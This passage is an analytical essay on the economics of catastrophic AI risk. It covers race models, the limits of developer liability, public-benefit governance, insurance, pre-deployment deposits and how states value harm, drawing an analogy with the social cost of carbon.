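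*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on what happens when the race ends. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs always gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between making AI more capable and serving paying customers. Discoveries from safety research make every later system less dangerous, so a lab that advances more slowly reaches each level of capability with better protection.

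A catastrophe destroys what all three labs own, whichever of them causes it. If none happens, half of the industry's value goes to the winner of a contest, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Gan assumes that labs racing at full speed put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The time and the risk are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then considers a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint value. Under that rule, they would take 69 months and run a 5.8% risk.

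The difference comes from the contest and from what Gan calls the hazard externality. When a lab speeds up, it endangers all three labs but counts only the danger to itself. Gan removes each cause separately and then both together.

| What drives the labs | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
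| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 5.8%, which is 39% of the same gap. The shares differ because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm its speed does to the labs gives every advantage of speed, including a better chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to that harm.

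Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed. The common rule then leaves a 3.8% risk, and the contest explains less of the gap.

| Risk at full speed | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These shares partly reflect how Gan set up the model. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The other motives could not explain that speed, so the contest had to. If he keeps that strength but halves the prize's share of the industry's value, removing the contest first closes 86% of the gap instead of 91%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would put at least half of their computing power into capability research even without the contest.

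A merger of the three labs would remove both forces. The merged company would win the prize whatever its speed, and it would own everything its speed endangered. In Gan's formulas, labs accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, by more than a threshold. That threshold is 8.3% a month for racing labs but 0.25% for a single lab, the same as under the common rule. A sole developer would therefore also take 69 months and run a 5.8% risk.

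The developer would have to be free of rivals for that whole period, which is more than four years longer than full-speed development would take. If the labs can delay by no more than 12 months, perhaps because a foreign competitor would then catch up, the best common rule still leaves a 47% risk, so a leader with a one-year head start is far from being in a sole developer's position.

It would also have to be patient. The 0.25% is the labs' discount rate, equal to 3% a year, and it is the only drawback of delay that Gan's labs consider. A sole developer whose investors wanted 9% a year would be in the same position as the labs in the third row of the first table, and would accept a 12% risk. If they wanted 33% a year, it would be in the same position as the labs in the second row and accept a 33% risk.

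### Harm to people outside the labs

Gan's hazard externality is harm that the labs do to one another, whereas the external loss defined earlier falls on people who own no part of any lab. A merger ends the harm between labs but doesn't change the external loss. Gan states that the calculation leaves out losses outside the labs and the benefits to customers beyond what they pay. A 5.8% risk is therefore best for the labs' owners, and the best level for the world could be lower or higher.

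If a catastrophe were ten times as bad for the world as for the labs, and the benefits of AI went only to the labs, a planner would accept another month of delay for a tenth of the usual reduction in hazard. Extending Gan's curve suggests that the planner would take about eight years and bring the risk down to about 3%. With safety research fixed at 5% of computing power, going even slower could not bring the risk below about 2.7%, because the systems that exist at the start are already slightly dangerous. Putting a quarter of all computing power into safety research also helps. The common rule then leaves a 4.1% risk, while racing labs speed up and still run a 54% risk.

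Cutting the risk from 5.8% to 2.7% is a small step compared with the fall from 75%, but it would save about 250 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive. A sole developer in Gan's model would have no reason to take that step, because its own losses in a catastrophe are too small to justify the wait.

The first large reduction in risk is much easier to justify selfishly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, studies one lab whose regulator limits both the monthly hazard and the delay. One policy cuts the risk from 75% at full speed to 8%, but customers lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, or 13% of the value of five years' services. Gan doesn't put risk and services on one scale, but the figures allow a rough comparison. Even if the lab collected the whole value of its services, it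 would gain from the policy as long as a catastrophe cost it more than about a fifth of their five-year value. Most developers that expected to stay in business would have that much at stake.

### How much of the gap rivals explain

In Gan's model, nearly all of the possible reduction in risk comes from removing the rivals. That lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, and slowing down further for the sake of outsiders could lower it by at most 3 more. Tan's model produces almost the opposite result. With the figures above, a racer deploys once the system is worth 1.1, a lone actor once it is worth 12.2, and a planner for a hundred parties once it is worth 1,112. Removing the rival therefore closes only about 1% of the gap between the racer and the planner.

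The models differ because of what a developer can do about the risk. In Gan's model, waiting sacrifices little and makes AI much safer, so even an owner who cares only about the labs will wait for years. In Tan's example, the risk is 10% whatever the developer does, so the developer can only decide whether the prize is worth the risk. An outsider's loss then matters as much as the developer's own, and there may be a great many outsiders. The objection that a developer's own stake is restraint enough is therefore more plausible where safety research works well and the developer loses little by waiting than where the risk is hard to reduce and the prize is large.

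How large the remaining gap is in practice depends on how much a particular developer would lose and how much everyone else would. This can't be determined from either model. Tan's hundred parties and the tenfold loss in the extension of Gan's model are only illustrations.

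## What a firm stands to lose

A company can lose only what it has, so if an accident does more damage than the company can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims or the taxpayers bear the rest. Limited liability also stops victims from pursuing the shareholders' houses and savings, so shareholders lose no more than the value of their shares.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability for an accident exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own.

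A later article, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts this in a formula. Somebody with assets *y* takes care that costs *x*, and causes harm *h* with probability *p*(*x*). They choose *x* to minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

Here min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the assets and the harm. A planner would minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The two sums are equal as long as the harm is smaller than the assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, the planner's sum keeps growing with the harm, while the injurer's stays the same. A firm worth $1 trillion therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills everybody than one that costs the world $2 trillion.

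Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely, and an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

In Shavell's model, the injurer loses money only because a court makes it pay. An AI developer could also lose its business in the catastrophe itself. If a catastrophe destroyed the economy, the developer would be ruined whether or not anyone sued, and liability would add nothing to its loss. Liability matters more when the developer would survive, for example if terrorists used its system to design a virus that killed a million people. A court could then take at most the developer's assets.

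Bankruptcy also makes safety slightly cheaper for the firm. As Shavell notes, citing work by Randolph Beard, victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety. If the chance of a ruinous accident is 2%, a dollar of safety costs the firm about 98 cents, because it had a 2% chance of losing that dollar anyway. In theory this could make a poor firm too careful, but the effect is tiny when catastrophe is unlikely.

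The legal rule makes a bigger difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell proves that a negligence rule can lead a firm to take full care even if it couldn't pay for all the harm, because a firm that takes full care isn't liable. Suppose that liability is the firm's only potential loss, and that each extra dollar spent on safety removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Full care is then cheaper than risking liability for any firm whose assets are at least 37% of the harm. A firm worth $1.75 trillion would take full care to avoid harm of up to about $4.8 trillion, but would take less care and risk bankruptcy if the potential harm were larger.

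A negligence rule works well only if courts know how much care is enough. Cristian Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice courts compare a firm with the rest of its industry. A sole developer has no other firms to be compared with, so its own habits could become the standard.

### What leading developers are worth

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, its main rival, OpenAI, was reported to be worth $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). ABC News also lists Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

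The table compares these values with the loss from a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people alive. At $14.2 million per life, the value used by the US Department of Transportation, the global loss is about $116,000 trillion. That excludes people who would have been born later.

| Company | Value | Value per person alive | Number of deaths with the same value | Share of the global loss borne |
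|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $152 | 88,000 | 1/93,000 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $213 | 123,000 | 1/67,000 |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | $238 | 137,000 | 1/60,000 |
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | $463 | 268,000 | 1/31,000 |

Anthropic reaches the cap at about 123,000 deaths. At $1 million a life, the figure in the earlier example, it would bear about 1/4,700 of the loss if everyone died.

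All of these companies have competitors. A company that was the only one with advanced AI could be worth much more and would then bear a larger share of the global loss, but even if it were worth $100 trillion, its share would be less than 0.1%.

Victims could collect much less than the market value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Most of the remaining value is expected future profit, which would vanish if customers left or a government shut the company down. Market value is still the better guide to how careful the owners would want to be, because they would lose it even if the victims never received it.

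Trout was more reassuring in December 2025, concluding that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, was not the industry's main problem. He asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, which he judged to be the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could. Many start-ups might not have been able to, including Anthropic, which his paper valued at about $60 billion, and perhaps OpenAI, at $300 billion. Those valuations now look very low, and Anthropic could pay $20 billion out of the cash it holds.

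But $20 billion is the value of only about 1,400 lives. Trout's conclusion is reasonable for a large industrial accident but has little bearing on a catastrophe that kills millions. He also considered other problems more important, such as the race for market share and competitors' ability to copy safety research. A sole developer would face neither, so more of the remaining problem would come from the cap on what it can lose.

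### The people in charge would die too

Bankruptcy can limit a company's financial losses, but an executive whose product could kill everyone risks dying too, which is a strong personal reason to make it safe.

Adding the lives of decision-makers to the company's losses changes very little. If a company has 5,000 staff and each values their own life at $14.2 million, their lives add $71 billion, or about 4% of Anthropic's market value.

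This sum understates the effect, however, because executives don't pay for safety themselves. The shareholders do. Suppose an executive owns a fraction *f* of a company that would lose *L* in a catastrophe, and values her own life at *v*. If the company spends *s* on safety, leaving a risk of *p*, her personal expected cost is:

*fs* + *p*(*fL* + *v*)

Dividing by *f* shows that she would choose the same safety spending as a company with a loss of *L* + *v*/*f*. The less of the company she owns, the more of the other shareholders' money she would spend to protect her own life. If she owns 1%, her life adds only $1.4 billion to *L*. If she owns one hundred-thousandth of Anthropic, or $17.5 million of shares, it adds $1.4 trillion and nearly doubles the loss. If each dollar spent on safety removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, she would then leave about 45% less risk than a company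 with a loss of *L* alone.

That improvement is real but small compared with a factor of 67,000. Because the planner counts 8.2 billion lives and she counts only her own, her fear of death alone would make her as careful as the planner only if she paid no more than about one eight-billionth of the cost of safety.

Very rich people would probably pay more to stay alive. If a founder with 1% of the company valued his life at $10 billion, that would add $1 trillion to the loss counted, still far less than the global loss. Most people would also demand more than a tenth of $14.2 million to accept a 10% chance of dying. But some leaders hope AI will lengthen their own lives, which gives them a reason to hurry.

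However highly executives value their own lives, their fear of dying doesn't increase with the number of other people who would die. An executive who cared only about herself would worry as much about an explosion at headquarters that would kill her as about the end of humanity, if both were equally likely.

The behaviour of today's executives is hard to interpret. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI has a 10–25% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Amodei has kept building AI, which could mean that fear for one's own life is a weak restraint. But he has rivals, and if he stopped, a rival's AI might kill him anyway. He might be much more cautious if he ran a company without rivals.

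### Reputation and future profits

A developer that hurts people may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments. Trout criticises the simple judgment-proof model for leaving out these losses. The model includes only what a firm owns today and omits its future profits, the privileges it would lose in bankruptcy, and all non-financial losses.

Future profits add a lot to what a firm stands to lose. Anthropic's market value is about 13 times the money it has on hand. But market value already includes the profits that investors expect, so adding reputation separately would count it twice. Shavell writes in a note that a firm that would also lose its gain *g* from the activity acts as though its assets were *y* + *g* rather than *y*. It takes more care, but still too little as long as *y* + *g* is less than the harm.

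Losses of reputation and future profits are capped in the same way. A company can lose no more than all of its future profits, and a catastrophe that kills a million people would probably eliminate them as surely as one that kills everyone.

Below the cap, reputation can be a powerful restraint. A scandal that cut a tenth from Anthropic's value would cost its owners $175 billion. A sole developer's customers would have no other supplier, but they could stop using AI, or the government could ban it. Trout worries that after an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, the public would turn against every AI company, so each has too little reason to protect a reputation that it shares with the others. A sole developer would not have this problem, because it would bear all of the damage to AI's reputation itself.

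The cap on a developer's losses could also be lower than the company's value. If the whole economy depended on a sole developer, a government might well rescue it, and a developer that expected a rescue would count less than its full loss. Economists call this charity hazard. Managers may discount the loss further. Trout notes that they answer to investors every quarter and usually hold their posts for only a few years, so a very rare accident will probably happen after they leave.

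### Companies with a public mission

None of this applies to a company that cares about outsiders. Even a little concern would make a large difference, because other people's losses are so large. If Anthropic's directors gave those losses just a thousandth of the weight they gave the company's own, they would count another $116 trillion, making the loss that guides their decisions nearly 70 times as large. A public mission could therefore give a company far more reason for caution than fear of death or lost profits, provided that the mission affects its decisions.

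Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Willison (2026) found in Anthropic's incorporation documents that its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity".

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares, identifies it as a Delaware corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests against its stated benefit and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The law doesn't set the weights, so directors could say they had balanced these interests whether they gave outsiders a thousandth of the weight of shareholders or equal weight. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors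 struck the balance, so the people who would die in a catastrophe have no such right.

Public benefit status does give directors more freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). In 2022 Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that by letting directors turn down money for the sake of the public, but they must still be willing to do so. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

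Who the directors are may therefore matter more than what the charter requires of them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Before the share sale, the trust filled four of the board's seven seats, although one was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check what it requires the trustees to consider.

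Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's October filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single share. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance with no particular focus on AI safety.

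This structure protects the company from shareholders who want quick profits, but it doesn't oblige the founders to consider anyone else's losses. Some of their promises suggest that they would give those losses considerable weight. Ortutay reports that they have committed to give away 80% of their wealth and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A founder who keeps only a fifth of his gains also has less to win personally by risking his life.

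Mowshowitz finds the filing itself less reassuring. It mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. A sole developer would have no other companies to wait for, so that condition would no longer apply.

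OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put somebody else's interests first, so on its face this is a promise to act like the planner. But humanity can't take OpenAI to court for breaking it. The charter's most concrete commitment is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. That commitment would never apply to a sole developer, because it would have no competitors.

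When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security. This is a firmer obligation than the usual duty to balance the two, and a public official is much better placed to enforce it than the public is. The directors must still decide how much safety the mission requires.

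### Liability and near misses

If a developer doesn't voluntarily count other people's losses, the law can try to make it pay for them. Wider liability would help with harms that developers now avoid paying for, but it can't make a company pay more than it has. The SAFE AI Act, a proposed American law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

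Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the cap on a firm's losses in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an accident does limited damage but could easily have been far worse, he would have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, while the courts still function and the company can still pay.

Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would cost outsiders $50 trillion. No company could pay that. But a charge of $500 billion after each near miss would have the same expected cost, and a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay it. Each charge is still capped at the company's value, so the charges can make this company account for at most $175 trillion of harm from a catastrophe, 100 times its value. Covering the death of everyone alive would take about 67,000 near misses per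 catastrophe.

Weil's method works only if near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. Otherwise, a developer might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures but not the deadly one. The developer would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, and a catastrophe might happen without a near miss before it. American law is also an obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages are constitutional. The awards Weil proposes could be thousands of times the ordinary damages.

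### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, bought coverage for the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for the part that would otherwise fall on the victims. A company that cares only about its average gain would never buy such a policy.

A government can make insurance compulsory. Shavell imagines somebody with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the expected cost to that person is $1,000. If the person must buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the same activity costs five times as much. If the insurer can see how careful its customer is, it can cut the premium as the risk falls, which makes the reward for extra care five times as large too.

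If the insurer can't see how careful a customer is, insurance can make things worse, because the customer has less to fear from an accident and has already spent some of their assets on the premium. Shavell finds that requiring people to have a minimum amount of assets may then be better. But any such requirement excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm.

There is some evidence that compulsory insurance works. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's study of drilling, which find that firms with few assets take too little care and that insurance requirements help. Insurance seems to reduce rare disasters such as oil spills, but it does little good for small, frequent pollution and sometimes does harm.

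Trout recommends requiring only the few most advanced AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, including failures of critical infrastructure and harm from biological weapons. A developer couldn't use its own insurer. Trout expects that the market won't offer much more than $500 million of cover unless the government steps in. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if they don't.

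A sole developer couldn't form a mutual, since there would be no other developer to share it with. Trout wants to forbid insurers owned by a single developer, so the government would have to use his fallback and compel outside insurers to take part.

The insurance would also do little to make the developer take more of the potential harm into account. Anthropic could already pay $2 billion many times over, and even the market's $20 billion limit is only about 1% of Anthropic's value. Insurers told Trout that smaller policies cost up to 10% of the cover a year, and at that rate $2 billion of cover would cost up to $200 million a year. The main benefit would be that an insurer with its own money at stake would inspect the developer and could insist on precautions. American Nuclear Insurers does this for nuclear power stations, employing nuclear engineers and adjusting each plant's premium after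 an inspection. AI insurers would probably begin by basing premiums on cruder measures, such as the size of the business, which would discourage risky projects but do less to make them safer.

A law can also cap a firm's liability directly, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for the American nuclear industry. The operator of each large nuclear power station buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor. The insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress would decide what to do about any further damage.

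The shared layer makes up nearly all of that money, and it gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. A sole AI developer would have no fellow operators. A similar law with the same $16 billion limit would protect a company like Anthropic from paying victims more than 1% of its value. Trout acknowledges that limits can weaken the incentive for safety but expects the effect to be small if the limit is high. A limit also makes it easier to find insurers.

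Nobody can buy insurance against extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or pay. Trout argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely. He also suggests that the government could charge premiums for risks that no company will insure. The government would never pay out for extinction, so the premium would in effect be a tax on risk. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of everyone dying would require a tax of about $1.2 trillion a year to match the expected loss.

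### Collateral before deployment

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan considers making a developer hand over money in advance. His model, as before, has two parties that would each lose *D* in a catastrophe, and a system that is safe with probability π and costs *I* to deploy. Suppose that whoever deploys an unsafe system must also pay a charge, *C*. If the winner takes the whole prize, a racing developer deploys once the system is worth more than:

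[*I* + (1 − π)*C*]/π

The developer's own loss cancels out, as before. The planner's threshold is [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*]/π, so the two thresholds match when *C* is 2*D*. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

The charge for a sole developer follows from Tan's formulas, though he doesn't calculate it. A sole developer already counts its own loss, so it deploys once the system is worth more than [*I* + (1 − π)(*D* + *C*)]/π, where *C* is the charge. This matches the planner's threshold when *C* equals *D*, the loss to the outsider. With the earlier figures of π = 0.9, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a charge of 100 on a sole developer raises its threshold to the planner's 23.3, while a racer needs a charge of 200.

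With two parties, removing the rival halves the charge. With a hundred parties, a racer would need to pay 100*D* and a sole developer 99*D*. When a catastrophe would harm billions of people, the charge is almost the same with or without a race.

A charge due only after everyone is dead wouldn't deter a developer, because no court could collect it and the developer would lose everything in the catastrophe anyway. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money before deployment, either in an account with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed a system without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, even if the system turned out to be safe.

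Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He regards his rule as a practical target only for disasters people would survive, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. He also warns that a racing developer might give up its deposit to gain total dominance. A sole developer has less reason to do so, because no rival will gain dominance first while it waits for a certificate.

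Tying the forfeit to the certificate also makes the deposit much more affordable than Tan's rule suggests, because it only has to exceed what the developer would save by skipping the certificate, rather than equal the harm. In the earlier worked example, the developer's safety spending and expected loss came to $52 billion, while the planner spent $212 billion on safety. Meeting the planner's standard would therefore leave the developer about $160 billion worse off. A deposit somewhat larger than that would make complying worthwhile, even though the catastrophe would cost the world $8,000 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion on hand is already close to the deposit needed.

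This is the same advantage that Shavell found in the negligence rule, except that the decision is made before any harm occurs. The deposit scheme also has the same weakness, because someone other than the developer must know how much safety is enough and whether a system provides it. If the certificate is too easy to get, the developer recovers its deposit while the risk to the world remains.

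## What a state or a coalition of states would count

A firm can lose no more than it is worth, but a government that counts every citizen's life has no such cap, because each further death at home adds to its loss. A state that was the sole developer of advanced AI would therefore have far more reason to be careful than a company would, even if it ignored everyone abroad.

### A state's share of the loss

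Suppose the United States is the sole developer and counts only its own citizens. If a catastrophe kills the same fraction of people in every country, the US share of the loss equals its share of the world's population. That is 330 million of 8.2 billion people, or about 4% (1/25). Anthropic's share, if everyone died, was about 1/67,000.

When each dollar spent on safety removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, a developer that bears 1/25 of the loss leaves 25 times as much risk as the planner does. In the earlier worked example, the firm left 160 million expected deaths and the planner left 20,000. The United States would spend about $148 billion and leave about 500,000 expected deaths, about 20,000 of them American.

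Replacing the firm with a state therefore removes nearly all of the expected deaths, but still leaves 480,000 that the planner would have paid to prevent. If each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the last, the state leaves only five times as much risk as the planner would.

Larger countries would leave less risk. China, with about 1.4 billion people, would leave a risk about six times the planner's, while a country of 10 million would leave one 820 times the planner's.

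### Valuing lives by income

These figures give every life the same value. Because willingness to pay for safety rises with income, a simple alternative is to make the value of a life proportional to each country's income per person. A country's share of the global loss is then its share of the world's income.

The United States produces about 26% of the world's output at market exchange rates, so it would bear about the same share of the loss and leave only about four times as much risk as the planner would. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, its share is about 15%, and the risk it would leave is about seven times the planner's.

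The world would be no safer, however, because the United States would still count the same 330 million lives at the same American value, spend the same amount and leave the same risk. The gap looks smaller only because the planner now values the average foreign life at about an eighth of an American one, and so accepts more risk. The figure is lower for poor countries because people there have less money, and it is hard to see why that should make their deaths matter less.

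Income does affect how a poor state would behave. India has more than four times as many people as the United States but produces only about 3.5% of the world's output. If it valued its citizens' lives in proportion to their income, it would count a loss about a seventh as large as the United States would. If safety research cost both countries the same, India would leave about seven times as much risk in place.

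### What self-interest alone would justify

Two estimates suggest how much the United States should spend if it cared only about Americans. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They start from published estimates that put the combined risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people over the next century at 17% or more. If the risk is the same every decade, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

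The package includes prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new germs, and research on making AI systems do what people intend. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, that reduction is worth $646 billion to the United States, including $517 billion to Americans already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, and the benefits would then be more than five times the cost. Also assuming a higher value of life and a lower discount rate raises the benefits to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

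The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of this estimate, because it is the two writers' judgment and covers all three dangers together. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. But at the same cautious values, $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just 1 in 65,000.

On the same figures, a planner who valued every life worldwide at $7 million would pay almost $18 trillion for a 0.1-point reduction. The United States, acting only in its own interest, would reject any measure that achieved this at a cost between $646 billion and $18 trillion, unless others helped to pay.

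Jones considers only AI. His baseline, which leaves out future generations, calls for spending 15.8% of output a year for a decade against a 1% risk. It assumes that spending a full year's national output would eliminate half of the risk that money can remove. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, spending averages 8.1% of output a year.

The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because his equation includes ten years of risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are included, the first dollar spent on safety yields about 40 cents of benefit, and the optimal spending in the baseline is zero.

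Large spending can still be justified after this correction if the risk is higher. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected equation gives spending of about 8% of output a year. So the selfish case for very large budgets depends on how dangerous AI is, while Shulman and Thornley's much smaller budget would pay for itself with only a tiny improvement in safety.

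At a 1% risk, the United States would spend nothing in the corrected model, whereas a planner who valued every life in the world at $10 million would have it spend about a quarter of its output each year if it had to pay the full cost alone.

Reliable totals for current government spending on AI safety are hard to find. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023, which they call a promising step. That is a fiftieth of the $1 billion a year their package allots to AI. By their cautious method, $20 million pays for itself if it reduces the risk by 1 in 32 million. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, puts the shortfall at a factor of more than 1,000, but it measures spending against Jones's results and so has the same problem they do.

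We can't infer from low public spending on safety what a state would do as sole developer. Private companies build today's systems and pay for much of the safety work, while a government that ran the only project would set its own budget. But current spending gives little reason to assume that governments already spend what their own citizens' safety is worth.

### A measured case: carbon dioxide

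American officials have spent years working out how much of a global harm falls on Americans. The *social cost of carbon* is the dollar value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, including lost crops, flooding and deaths from heat. The gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a ton from Ohio does as much harm in Bangladesh as a ton from Dhaka. Agencies use the figure to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost, but first they must decide whose damage to include.

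GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, gives the clearest comparison. Using the same economic models and 3% discount rate, the damage from emissions in 2020 was $50 a ton worldwide and $7 a ton in the United States. The domestic share was 14%, between the country's shares of world population and world income. A government that counted only the $7 would reject any measure that cost between $7 and $50 per ton of emissions avoided.

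Successive governments have switched between the two. The table is based on the history in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Its dollar figures are the ones officials adopted, but they use different discount rates and price levels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out foreigners.

| Year | Administration | Whose damage counts | Value per ton |
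|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | Everyone's | $50 for 2030 emissions |
| 2017 | Trump | Americans' | $1 to $8, as used in a 2019 rule |
| 2021 | Biden | Everyone's | $89 for 2030 emissions |
| 2023 | Biden | Everyone's | $140 to $380 for 2030 emissions |
| 2025 | Trump | Americans', where the law requires any analysis | None in most cases |

According to the Congressional Research Service, the low figures of Trump's first term contributed to several decisions to repeal or weaken earlier rules. This is good evidence that a state that stops counting harm to foreigners also tolerates more of it. But carbon dioxide does its damage gradually, and a government might think differently about a sudden catastrophe.

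Even the domestic figure depends on what economists include. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) report that three existing models put the damage to Americans from a ton emitted in 2030 at $21, $24 and $36. When they combined estimates of lost national output with deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke, the estimates rose to between $46 and $99. Most of these economists work at the Environmental Protection Agency, though they write in their own names.

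Kopits and colleagues also point out that harm abroad can affect Americans through broken supply chains, lost investments, war and migration, and that nobody has measured these effects well. A state's share of the harm from an AI catastrophe could likewise exceed its share of the deaths. Americans would lose trading partners, for example, even if the disaster struck only foreign countries.

Supporters of the global figure add that a country which counts foreigners' losses may persuade other countries to do the same, which would benefit its own citizens. Sceptics doubt that others would fully reciprocate. The argument is weaker still for a sole AI developer, because no other country is building a comparable system that it could make safer in return.

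Under current US guidance, issued in May 2025 by the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, agencies must consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gas emissions unless the law requires more, and in nearly all cases must not put a money value on even those effects (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*). The guidance revoked a Biden-era value of $190 a ton of carbon dioxide (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

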